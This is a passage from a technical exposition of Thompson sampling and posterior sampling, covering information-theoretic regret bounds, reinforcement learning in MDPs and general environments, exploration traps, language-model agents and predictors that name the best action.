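*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives a second proof, which has much smaller bounds and better explains why the method works. The proof tracks the entropy of the best arm, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each arm's probability of being best. Entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, when ten arms are equally likely to be best, and zero when one arm is certain to be. The information gain in a round is the expected drop in H from seeing that round's result.

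Russo and Van Roy defined the information ratio as the square of the round's expected regret divided by its information gain. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes it as, roughly, the cost per bit of learning which action is best. A method with a low ratio can lose a lot in a round only if it expects to learn a lot. The proof has four steps:

1. Because Thompson sampling matches probabilities, its expected regret in a round is a sum over arms. Each term is the probability that the arm is best, multiplied by how much its expected reward would rise if someone revealed that it was best.
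2. The information gain is a sum over pairs of arms. Each term measures how far the news that one arm is best would shift the distribution of results on another (or on the same arm). If the news would shift an arm's expected reward by x, the divergence is at least 2x², by a result called Pinsker's inequality.
3. Regret involves only the K terms in which the two arms are the same, while the information gain contains all K² terms, none of them negative. Comparing the sums shows that the information ratio is at most K/2.
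4. The information gains cannot add up to more than H, the entropy at the start. Spreading them evenly over T rounds gives the largest possible total regret, √((K/2) × H × T).

The earlier hospital example shows what the ratio measures. Suppose one patient has recovered on the new drug and two have not. The probability that the drug is strong (80% cured) falls to 2/11, and its average chance of a cure is now 47%, below the familiar drug's 50%.

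| Choice for the next patient | Expected regret | Information gain | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar drug | 0.055 | 0 | Infinite |
| Thompson sampling | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.39 |
| New drug | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.13 |

The familiar drug is the best choice for this patient, but the hospital learns nothing by choosing it. The hospital will therefore make the same choice for every later patient, and if the new drug is strong, it will lose 0.3 recoveries per patient indefinitely. Thompson sampling has a slightly larger expected loss now but produces evidence. Its ratio of 0.39 is well under the limit of 1 for two arms.

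The table also shows that giving the new drug outright loses less per unit of information than Thompson sampling does. Russo and Van Roy wrote in 2014 that they had used their analysis to design an algorithm that outperforms Thompson sampling. The entropy argument applies to any algorithm with a low information ratio, and probability matching is one simple way to achieve that.

Structure in the problem can greatly reduce the ratio. If every round reveals the reward each arm would have given, the ratio is at most 1/2, however many arms there are. If d numbers describe each action and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them, the ratio is at most d/2. With a million actions described by ten numbers each, the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 830. A bound that treated the million actions as unrelated would be far above 10,000 and therefore useless. So regret can stay low even with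 a huge set of actions, provided the hypotheses connect the actions to one another.

With infinitely many actions, H can be infinite, and the formula then gives no limit. Dong and Van Roy avoided this problem by analysing a compressed version of the unknown parameters, assuming that similar actions have similar expected rewards. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) continues this work.

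### Ten arms and 10,000 rounds

Suppose there are ten arms with yes-or-no rewards, and the prior treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each arm. The best arm then has an average success rate of 10/11, while an arm picked at random has an average of 1/2. Choosing at random therefore loses about 0.41 on average in every round.

| Bayesian regret with K = 10 | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
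|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for the hardest prior, √(KT)/20 | 16 | 158 |
| Thompson sampling, entropy bound | 339 | 3,393 |
| Thompson sampling, Bubeck and Liu's bound | 4,427 | 44,272 |
| Thompson sampling, Russo and Van Roy's 2013 bound | 9,592 | 116,566 |
| Choosing at random | 4,091 | 409,091 |

The three rows for Thompson sampling describe the same algorithm and differ only in the proof. At 10,000 rounds, two of the three bounds are higher than the loss from choosing at random, which is a good reason not to read a regret bound as a forecast. Bubeck and Liu's bound drops below the loss from random choice only after about 11,700 rounds. The entropy bound is one-twelfth of that loss at 10,000 rounds and 1/120 of it at a million.

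The bound with the better rate is larger in practice. The entropy bound has an extra factor, √(H/2), which can grow with the number of arms, but it could exceed the other bound's constant of 14 only with more than 10¹⁷⁰ arms.

The entropy bound also falls when the prior is informative. Suppose earlier trials give one arm a 90% probability of being best, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. H then falls from 2.30 to 0.54, and the bound falls from 339 to 165.

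Thompson sampling can do much worse on individual problems than it does on average. Regret on any problem is never negative, so if the average is at most 339, the prior probability of a problem on which Thompson sampling loses more than 3,390 is at most one in ten. For problems with d unknown weights, Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, constructed cases in which the regret grows linearly for a time exponential in d.

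### How much room is left

Thompson sampling comes close to the minimum but does not reach it. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* compares it with an exact dynamic-programming solution for two arms. The paper uses the sum of the squared expected regrets over an endless run as the target, because this target does not change as the end of a run approaches. For Thompson sampling the sum is finite. With ten equally promising arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the entropy argument limits it to 11.5, so the expected number of rounds with an expected regret of 0.1 or more is at most 1,151, however long the run lasts.

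The comparison also partly answers the question of what Thompson sampling optimizes. Let M be the expected reward of the better arm, whichever it is, and x the expected reward of the algorithm's next choice. Thompson sampling picks the x that minimizes (M − x)² + νx. The first term favours the highest expected reward now. The second penalizes a higher x in proportion to ν, the covariance between the difference in the two arms' average rewards and the sign of that difference. ν is large when there is still a lot of doubt, measured in reward, about which arm is better. The minimum is at x = M − ν/2. In the hospital's case, ν is 0.119, and half of that is the expected regret of 0.060 in the table above.

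The exact solution has the same form but a different ν, which weighs the immediate loss against the value of what the algorithm would learn. In simulations with Gaussian rewards, its regret was substantially lower than Thompson sampling's. A single step of improvement, in which the algorithm looks one round ahead and assumes Thompson sampling is used afterwards, achieved much of this reduction.

A rule that is optimal for a different objective can do worse than Thompson sampling. The Gittins index, published in 1979, is the optimal rule for independent arms when each round's reward counts for slightly less than the one before. Because distant rewards are worth almost nothing, the rule eventually stops experimenting and may settle permanently on an inferior arm. If all rounds count equally, its regret can therefore grow linearly with the number of rounds.

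In some problems the randomness of Thompson sampling only increases its losses. *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (Singhvi, Zou and Bhattacharjee, 2026) gives the exact regret for a setting in which each round offers a few new random options, the reward depends on a very large number of unknown weights, and the number of rounds is proportional to the number of weights. The options already vary so much that every method learns at essentially the same speed. Greedy choice is therefore optimal to leading order, and Thompson sampling's total regret is between one and two times the minimum. After as many rounds as there are weights, with noise as large as the initial uncertainty about rewards, Thompson sampling loses about 1.62 times as much per round as greedy choice.

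This is a special case, and greedy choice fails badly at the hospital, where nobody learns about a drug without prescribing it. But it shows that Thompson sampling earns its reward by taking the best action under a well-informed belief, and that drawing that belief at random is worth the lost reward only when the draw leads to information that would not otherwise arrive.

### What the theorems require

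The Bayesian bounds hold when the problem is drawn from the prior the algorithm uses. A moderately wrong prior does limited damage. Russo and Van Roy showed in 2013 that if the algorithm's prior gives every set of problems at least a tenth of its correct probability, the Bayesian regret is at most ten times what it would be if that prior were right. This guarantee does not apply if the prior gives zero probability to something that can happen.

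The algorithm also has to draw from the exact posterior, though proofs exist for some deliberate changes to it. In *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (2023), Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues raised the likelihood to a power α below 1, so that each result counts for less. With α = 0.5, six recoveries among ten patients give a posterior of Beta(4, 3) instead of Beta(7, 5). They proved a logarithmic bound for fixed problems and a worst-case bound proportional to √(KT ln K), under mild conditions on the prior. This change widens the posterior in a known way, and the result does not extend to arbitrary errors in an approximate sampler.

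The algorithm must also observe the results of its actions. Otherwise the information gain is zero in every round, H stays at its initial value, and regret grows in proportion to T. The proofs require outcomes to be independent from round to round once the true hypothesis is fixed. This rules out tasks in which one action changes the situation for the next, which require separate bounds.

The argument still holds when the agent's actions are restricted. Russo and Van Roy considered an agent that can choose only from a changing set of cautious actions, such as those whose worst plausible reward is acceptable. Their bounds then measure regret against the best action in that set. The agent either comes close to the best possible performance or reaches a point where every better action is too risky to allow.

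Finally, someone has to supply the reward. In the 2014 proof, it is a fixed, known function of the observed outcome, whose only restriction is that its highest and lowest values differ by at most 1. The limit of 339 is the same whether the function rewards recoveries or deaths.

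## Posterior sampling over whole environments and long plans

The bandit bounds do not cover tasks in which one action changes the situation for the next. A robot that walks through a door has different choices afterwards, and a move that earns nothing now may be the only way to reach a large reward ten moves later.

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in one of several states and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy assigns an action to every state. A bandit is the special case with a single state and episodes that last one step.

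A hypothesis about an MDP is a complete table of rewards and transition probabilities. The agent draws one table from its posterior, finds the policy that would earn the most reward if the table were right, follows it for a whole episode, and updates on everything it saw. Finding that policy is harder than picking the higher of two cure rates, but ordinary dynamic programming can do it because the drawn table has no unknowns. The posterior is also manageable. The agent counts where each action has led from each state and uses the counts to update a Dirichlet distribution over the transition probabilities. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.

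Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this procedure and tested it on a chain of five states. Moving forward earns nothing until the agent reaches the fifth state, where each further forward move earns 10. Going back to the start from any state earns 2. One time in five, the agent does the opposite of what it chose. Over 1,000 steps, always choosing to move forward earns 3,677 on average, while always choosing to go back earns about 1,603.

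Strens also used a maze in which the agent collects flags on the way to a goal. Each of the maze's 264 states combines the agent's position with the flags it has already collected.

| Reward earned | Chain, first 1,000 steps | Chain, eighth 1,000 | Maze, first 20,000 steps | Maze, eighth 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with occasional random actions | 1,594 | 1,602 | 655 | 1,147 |
| Planning, plus a rule for trying neglected actions | 2,855 | 3,635 | 1,508 | 1,856 |
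| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 3,643 | 750 | 1,864 |

On the chain, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action without modelling the environment, never got past the small reward. Posterior sampling found the large reward within the first 1,000 steps. In the maze, posterior sampling at first earned half as much as the hand-made rule, presumably because early samples of such a large table are mostly wrong. It had caught up by the end, when both methods scored close to the best possible, which Strens estimated at 1,860 to 1,900.

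### Why one sample has to last a whole episode

Earlier Bayesian methods drew new samples as often as they could. Strens argued for keeping each hypothesis for several steps, because people testing an idea also stick to one course of action long enough to see whether it works.

An example from Russo and colleagues shows how much it matters whether an agent samples once per episode or at every step. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor, 20 steps from either end, and an episode lasts 20 steps. Two hypotheses are equally probable, one putting a large reward at the left end and the other at the right. An agent that draws a hypothesis once at the start walks straight to one end. What it finds there shows which hypothesis is true, so one episode is enough. An agent that draws again at every step is equally likely to go left or right each time. It reaches an end only if all 20 steps are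 in the same direction, which happens on average once in about 524,000 episodes.

Both agents have the same posterior, and both take the best action under the hypothesis they most recently drew. Until they learn something, each goes left with probability one half at every step. But the first agent chooses all its steps under the same hypothesis. Researchers call this deep exploration, which means taking a series of actions to get information that only becomes available at the end.

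*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) shows how the number of episodes needed to learn the best policy grows with the length N of a chain of states. Methods that account only for information gained at the next step need on the order of 2ᴺ episodes, while drawing one sample per episode takes at most about 2N on average. For a chain of 50 states, that is roughly a million billion episodes versus about 100.

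*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) reports a direct test with neural networks that received the chain only as raw pixels. The networks provided several different estimates of how much each action was worth, in place of an exact posterior, and the agent picked one estimate at random for each episode. A second version picked a new estimate at every step but was otherwise identical. Only the first version performed well on long chains.

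Probability matching applies to whole policies, as *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) describes it. Matching each action separately loses most of the benefit.

Some tasks never restart, so there is no natural moment to draw a new sample. *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (2017) proposes drawing one once the agent has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. A second rule keeps the intervals between draws from growing too quickly.

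### A regret bound for episodes

Strens offered no bound on the method's losses. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, supplied one and gave the method its usual name, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). For S states, A actions, episodes of τ steps and T steps in total, they proved that the Bayesian regret is at most proportional to

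τS√(AT ln(SAT)).

With one state and one-step episodes, this bound reduces to the √(AT) of the bandit bounds, apart from the logarithm. It holds for any prior over MDPs, provided the task is drawn from that prior. The known lower bound grows as √(SAT), so this bound is larger by a factor of about τ√S.

As in the bandit proofs, the true environment and the sampled one have the same distribution, given the data so far. The regret in an episode is what the best policy would earn in the true environment, minus what the sampled policy earns there. On average, the agent can expect the same from the best policy in the true environment as from the sampled policy in the sampled environment. Swapping one for the other leaves

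regret = (what the sample predicts its policy will earn) − (what that policy really earns).

On average, a wrong sample adds to the agent's regret only to the extent that it overestimates the reward of the plan based on it. If the sample predicts a reward of 8 for the episode and the plan really earns 3, the difference of 5 counts towards the regret. Errors about parts of the environment that the agent never visits while following the plan don't count. Carrying out the plan also gives the agent data about the places where the prediction was too high, which makes the same mistake less likely next time.

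Osband and colleagues compared PSRL with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with similar guarantees that plans as if the environment were as rewarding as the data plausibly allow. One test was RiverSwim, a chain of six states. Swimming left, with the current, always works and leads to a small reward. Swimming right often fails, but the reward at the far end is much larger. Over 10,000 steps with a restart every 20 steps, PSRL's regret was about 69 and UCRL2's was 1,260. Without restarts, the figures were 106 and 3,640. PSRL's regret was also lower on randomly generated MDPs with ten states and five actions, by a factor of about six with restarts and 15 without.

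The theorem does not predict results this good. With the constant from the proof, the regret bound for RiverSwim over 10,000 steps is about 318,000, although regret over that many steps cannot exceed 10,000. The bound becomes informative only after about 16 million steps. The theorem does establish that regret per step falls to zero at a known rate, and that total regret depends on the number of states and actions rather than the far larger number of possible policies.

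*Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) aims for tighter regret bounds that depend on the particular task, as the Lai–Robbins limit does for bandits. Its proof bounds the number of episodes the algorithm spends exploring.

### Any environment a computer could simulate

An MDP is still a simplified world, in which the agent sees the full state, the set of states is fixed, and the rules never change. A posterior over theories of the real world, like the one Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, would have to cover much more.

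*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) drops all three assumptions. It defines an environment as any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. Its theorem covers any countable class of environments, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The environments that a computer program could simulate form such a class, because programs can be listed. The prior must give positive probability to the true environment. A prior that halves with every extra bit of an environment's description gives positive probability to every computable environment.

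The agent discounts future rewards, so distant ones count for less. Its effective horizon is the number of steps it has to look ahead to cover all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the horizon is 230 steps for ε = 0.1 and 459 steps for ε = 0.01. The algorithm draws an environment from the posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. It also reduces ε towards zero over time, so with this kind of discounting it follows each sample for longer than the previous one.

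Write V*(t) for the expected discounted reward of the best possible behaviour from time t onwards in the true environment, and V(t) for that of the Thompson sampling agent, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem is that for every environment in the class,

E[V*(t) − V(t)] → 0 as t → ∞.

Leike and colleagues call this asymptotic optimality in mean. In their proof, a hypothesis loses weight if it keeps making wrong predictions about the agent's experience. After a long time, nearly all the weight belongs to hypotheses that make almost the same predictions about what the agent will see if it keeps choosing plans the same way. Because the agent regularly follows the best plan of each hypothesis that keeps its weight, these hypotheses must also agree about the results of those plans.

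Suppose the agent now draws a surviving hypothesis that is false. The truly best plan is worth about as much under this hypothesis as it is in reality. The agent follows the plan that is best under the hypothesis, so under the hypothesis that plan is worth at least as much as the truly best one. It is also worth about as much in reality as the hypothesis predicts. The agent therefore does nearly as well as it possibly could, even though the hypothesis is false.

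So the agent may never find out which theory is true. Its posterior concentrates on the theories that the agent's own behavior cannot distinguish from the truth. Leike and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling explores only the plans that some hypothesis considers optimal, so the agent's predictions about other plans can stay wrong forever. They call this exploration more reward-oriented than exploration that seeks information. It is efficient for an agent that wants reward, but someone who wants a correct model of the world would need a different method.

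The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the agent could do badly for a billion years and still satisfy it. No one can run the algorithm over all computable environments either, because no computer could calculate the posterior or the optimal plans.

### AIXI and the prior that never loses its grip

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, starts from the same kind of prior over computable environments. It applies Garrabrant's averaging rule to all future rewards instead of drawing a hypothesis. This is optimal by the agent's own expectations, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy indefinitely.

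A dogmatic prior can be built around any computable policy, however pointless. It combines an ordinary universal prior with a hypothesis that the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but that after a single departure every reward will be zero forever. If the hypothesis has weight 1 and the universal prior has weight 0.1, the hypothesis has a probability of about 91%. On a scale where 1 is the maximum reward forever, the agent then expects at most about 0.09 from any departure, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Following the policy produces no evidence for or against the hypothesis, so its probability never changes.

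This is a general form of Garrabrant's wolf hypothesis, and Thompson sampling deals with it in the same way. About 9% of its draws come from the ordinary part of the prior, and some of those will lead to a departure. The first reward above zero after a departure permanently refutes the threat. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for agents that learn alongside other agents, still lists Thompson sampling among the standard repairs for AIXI.

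However, a Bayesian agent can also have a sensible reason to stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. Each step's reward counts 10% less than the previous step's. At the start, trying the second action once is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.59 against 0.50 for the safe action. But after a failed try at step 100, the probability that the date will never come is 102/103 and another try is worth at most 0.46, so the Bayesian agent never tries the second action again.

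If the date was step 200, the agent loses half the available reward forever. Thompson sampling would still draw a "later date" hypothesis about once in 103 draws, so it would eventually try again and find out. If the date never comes, Thompson sampling keeps losing reward on failed tests, though less and less often. Leike and colleagues use a similar example to show that its mistakes never stop completely, even though their probability goes to zero. This is why the theorem holds "in mean" and not in the stronger sense that the gap almost surely closes and stays closed.

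Persistence can lose a lot of reward in the short run. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.999, and exactly one of 100 other arms gives 1 while the rest give nothing. No hypothesis makes the 0.999 arm the best, so Thompson sampling never pulls it. Instead it tries the other arms and loses about 50 units of reward before it finds the right one. Always pulling the 0.999 arm loses only 0.1 over 100 rounds, and would take about 50,000 rounds to lose as much. Leike and colleagues, who analysed this family of problems, conclude that Thompson sampling can score very badly by the Bayesian agent's own standard.

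### Recoverability and traps

An agent can converge to the best possible behaviour "from time t onwards" even after a mistake it can't undo, such as falling down a well, because the criterion considers only what the agent can still achieve. Regret is stricter, because it compares the agent with one that behaved optimally from the start.

To bound the regret, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable. In the definition, one agent behaves as badly as possible until time t, another behaves optimally until then, and both follow the best policy afterward. The environment is recoverable if the difference in the reward they can expect from then on shrinks to zero as t grows. If this holds and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time, Thompson sampling's regret is sublinear, which means that the average loss per step goes to zero.

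Recoverability is a strong condition, and it fails wherever a mistake is permanent. With a constant discount rate, the horizon stays fixed, so the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery. If the horizon slowly grows, the condition holds in any environment with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other.

Suppose an agent can pull a lever or leave it alone, and leaving it alone gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Under the "treasure" hypothesis, pulling it gives 1 per step forever, and under the "trap" hypothesis it gives 0 forever. The trap has a probability of 99%, and nothing the agent sees before pulling the lever can change that. Thompson sampling has a 1% chance of drawing "treasure" each time it samples, and it pulls the lever when it does. The chance that it has not yet pulled the lever is 37% after 100 draws and 0.7% after 500. A Bayesian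 agent that maximizes expected reward never pulls the lever, because the expected reward per step is about 0.01 for pulling it and 0.5 for leaving it alone. Scientist AI's Predictor would assign a 99% probability to ruin from pulling the lever.

No exploration rule can avoid the trap and still be asymptotically optimal. In the treasure world, an agent that might never pull the lever would fall short by 0.5 with a probability that never shrinks to zero, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to pull it eventually. The trap world looks identical until the lever is pulled, so the agent pulls it there too. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, a shorter version of the paper by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, puts it informally: "either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

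Cohen and colleagues generalized this into a theorem. They assume that no agent can keep its rewards close to the maximum forever in the true environment. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must then keep trying every computable course of action in any situation that keeps recurring. If it stopped, it would ignore the possibility that one more repetition brings perfect rewards. The agent will therefore eventually cause any event, such as its own destruction, unless it runs out of recognizable opportunities with at least some fixed chance of causing that event. They conclude that the agent ends up either "destroyed" or "incapacitated", where incapacitated means that it can no longer destroy itself.

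The theorem has two versions, one for each of two definitions of asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as "weakly" asymptotically optimal, but the 2016 paper they cite for this left the question open. The lever argument doesn't depend on the answer, because it only needs convergence in mean.

They also ran a small experiment in a grid of 100 squares. About a fifth of the squares held traps, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Thompson sampling and two other exploring agents explored until they fell into a trap. A fourth agent, Mentee, did much better by leaving all exploration to a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. It consulted the mentor on about 7% of steps. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that its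 reliance on the mentor falls to zero. However, it is no longer guaranteed to find the best behaviour, and it can still enter a trap if it acts on its own mistaken judgement.

Michael Cohen later co-authored the 2025 paper that proposed Scientist AI. The design fits well with these results, since a system with no drive to experiment does not take actions just to see what happens. The same results also show a drawback of the design, because some questions can be answered only by experiment.

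### Language models that draw the hypotheses

PSRL needs a posterior that a program can store and sample from, but nobody has one for most tasks described in words. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) assigns PSRL's steps to three language models. The first reads a written summary of what the agent knows, including how uncertain it is, and writes one specific hypothesis. The second chooses the actions that would be best if that hypothesis were true. After the episode, the third rewrites the summary to reflect the results.

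In the word game Wordle, the hypothesis is a possible target word, and the agent uses one attempt to guess it. In a similar task, the agent had eight attempts to find a lock's code among 720 possibilities, with feedback on each digit. In both games, it had lower regret than three existing designs for language-model agents. None of its prompts included an instruction to explore. Reflexion, one of the three existing designs, has a model write itself advice after each attempt. The early advice tended to be general encouragement to try new letters or digits.

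Planning was the agent's weak point. On a version of RiverSwim with only three states, the agent failed with GPT-4o, which could not keep track of all the transitions. With o1-mini, a stronger reasoning model, its regret was about the same as ordinary PSRL's. The same upgrade barely helped Reflexion, which stopped swimming upstream and collected the small reward instead. The planning failures returned on a longer river. Both models date from 2024, so these results are poor evidence of what current models can do.

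The samples were not true posterior samples either. Arumugam and Griffiths varied the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, in a five-armed bandit. At a temperature of 1 or below, the "sample" often favoured the arm with the most successes so far, and the agent behaved greedily. At 1.2, the agent explored more and beat ordinary Thompson sampling over 100 rounds. Exploration thus depended on a setting unrelated to the evidence, and the regret theorems do not cover such a sampler. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) treats the written posterior as an acceptable compromise, less statistically rigorous but something a program can run.

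*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) describes a related method, without a model of the environment, for robots that follow written instructions. A vision-language model proposes different wordings of a task, the robot tries one for a whole attempt, and the vision-language model uses the results to choose better wordings. Each wording selects a complete behaviour, much as each sampled environment does in PSRL.

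Arumugam and Griffiths also tested their agent on a customer service task, where it had 20 turns to find and fix a fault by asking questions and suggesting solutions. GPT-4o wrote the prior, a list of possible causes with a probability for each. Sometimes the real cause was not on the list, and PSRL has no step for adding one. Even so, the rival agents did not do significantly better. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the real cause, without marking it as the right one, their agent did far better than all the rivals.

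## Choosing by prediction alone, with no separate maximization step

In these results, the optimizing happens in the line of the algorithm that picks the best action under the drawn hypothesis. Scientist AI's Predictor has no such line and doesn't maximize on its own, because it only outputs probabilities. But whoever asks it a question can build maximization into the question.

### Asking which action is best

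Suppose a hospital group has records of many thousands of past trials, whose true cure rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each record contains the early results and a note, added years later, of which arm turned out to cure more patients. Among the trials that began with six of ten patients recovering on arm A and one of two on arm B, arm B turned out better in 5/13 of them. A predictor fitted to the records therefore gives arm B a probability of 0.38 of being better, without drawing or comparing any cure rates. If a program chooses the next patient's treatment at random, giving each arm its predicted probability of being better, then adds the result to the data and repeats the process, it is running Thompson sampling.

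Leike and colleagues give the general form of this identity. Write w(ν) for the posterior probability of an environment ν, and π\*(ν) for the policy that is optimal in it. The Thompson sampling policy is then

π = Σ w(ν) × π\*(ν),

the posterior-weighted average of the optimal policies. A Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward works in the opposite order, averaging first and optimizing afterwards. Once somebody has worked out the best policy for each environment, Thompson sampling needs no further access to the reward.

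In the hospital example, the maximization is now in the definition of the "better" arm, which depends on comparing two cure rates. It is also in the notes, because somebody had to follow both arms for years to make that comparison. If the notes recorded the worse arm instead, the same training would produce a predictor whose samples steer patients towards the worse drug just as efficiently.

Smaller changes to the question matter too. Asking which arm has the higher cure rate leads to Thompson sampling, while asking which arm would do better for the next patient leads to drawing imaginary outcomes, a method that hardly improves as data accumulate. If the program always takes the most probable answer instead of sampling one, it follows the plurality rule.

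### A controller derived from a prediction problem

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, arrived at the same rule without setting out to maximize reward. They imagined a designer who doesn't know the environment but has a suitable controller for each one it might be. The designer wants a single controller that behaves as much as possible like the one suited to the actual environment. They measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the possible environments and over time.

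For an agent that only watches, the solution is the ordinary Bayesian predictor. For an agent that acts, it is what they call the Bayesian control rule:

P(next action) = Σ P(action | m, history) × P(m | history),

where m stands for one possible environment together with its controller. The agent draws an m from the posterior and does what that controller would do. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010) identifies this as a probability matching method.

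Up to a constant, the mismatch is the log loss that developers commonly use to train predictors. Suppose B is the better arm with probability p and a forecaster gives it probability q. The expected log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This is the negative logarithm of Garrabrant's geometric average, so it is smallest at q = p. Training a system only to forecast the best action therefore gives it exactly the action probabilities that Thompson sampling requires.

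The utility enters before the rule starts running. Ortega and Braun suggest building each controller by finding the policy with the highest expected utility in its environment, and they warn that this is often intractable. The rule then mixes whatever controllers it has. Under two conditions on a finite set of environments, they proved that it converges to the right controller, whatever that controller is for. (The theorem for general environments dropped both conditions.)

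In tests on bandits with ten levers, averaged over 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps, the control rule ended level with the Gittins index, which did better early on but needed several hours of computation beforehand. A method that usually pulled the best-looking lever, and occasionally a random one, stopped improving and pulled the best lever only 60% of the time. In a 7 × 7 grid with a goal and several tempting dead ends, the control rule ended with an average reward of 0.358 per step. R-learning, a standard method for such tasks, reached 0.306 with the best of three exploration settings.

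### Why a sampler must not learn from its own choices

The posterior in the Bayesian control rule changes only when the environment produces an observation, so the agent's own actions do not count as evidence. Ordinary Thompson sampling follows this rule automatically, because the program counts recoveries and failures and never treats its choice of an arm as evidence for that arm. Counting actions as evidence is an easy mistake when a single predictor models actions and outcomes together, as a language model does with text.

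*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so every opened box in a record of the expert's behaviour contains the prize. A system trained on the record doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own pick as one of the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is still one half.

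They call this self-delusion, and the remedy is to treat the system's own actions as interventions. An intervention is an action set from outside, so it carries no information about what caused it. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation, the two ways of updating are:

- action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

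The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken action a if θ were true. This factor belongs in the calculation when the expert acted, because the expert knew θ. The system did not know θ, so its action gives no evidence about θ.

The error can be bad enough that failing with an action makes a system more likely to repeat it. Ortega and colleagues consider a bandit with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a system imitating this expert happens to pull arm 3 repeatedly and gets nothing each time.

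| Probability that arm 3 is best | At the start | After 1 failure | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own pulls count as evidence | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Own pulls count as interventions | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Each failure should divide the odds on arm 3 by three. But an expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so a system that mistakes its own pull for the expert's also multiplies the odds by six. For that system, each failure doubles the odds. In Ortega and colleagues' published example runs, two of the three deluded systems spent most of their 20 rounds on a wrong arm. All three systems that treated their pulls as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best one.

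Language models face the same problem whenever they continue a text that they partly wrote themselves. A chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu may then read its own sentence as if it came from someone who had seen the menu. The effect is small when other observations settle the matter and large when they don't. (LawZero's design for Scientist AI also treats predictions as interventions.)

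Ortega and colleagues propose a training scheme that prevents the error. The system predicts the expert's next action, samples an action from that prediction, and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the system gave to the expert's action. The system's own action stays in the history, but the system learns not to treat it as if an informed expert had chosen it.

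This requires an expert who can respond to situations the system has created. Recordings are not enough, because they don't show what would have followed an action the expert didn't take. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues described learning such a policy from recordings alone as an open problem.

### A transformer trained only to name the best action

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which is very close to the predictor with the trial records. Each training example starts with a random task, such as a five-armed bandit. The network receives the current state and a set of past actions and results from the task, and predicts the optimal action. The loss is the log loss on that prediction, and it includes no reward for exploring or for what happens after anyone acts on the prediction.

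The network's weights stay fixed during a new task. A program draws an action from the network's prediction, carries it out, adds the result to the input and repeats. At first there is no data, so the five arms look about equally likely to be best and the choices are close to random. The prediction sharpens as results come in. On 200 test bandits, with rewards that varied randomly around each arm's average, DPT's regret over 500 rounds matched that of a UCB algorithm and of ordinary Thompson sampling, although nobody had trained it to explore.

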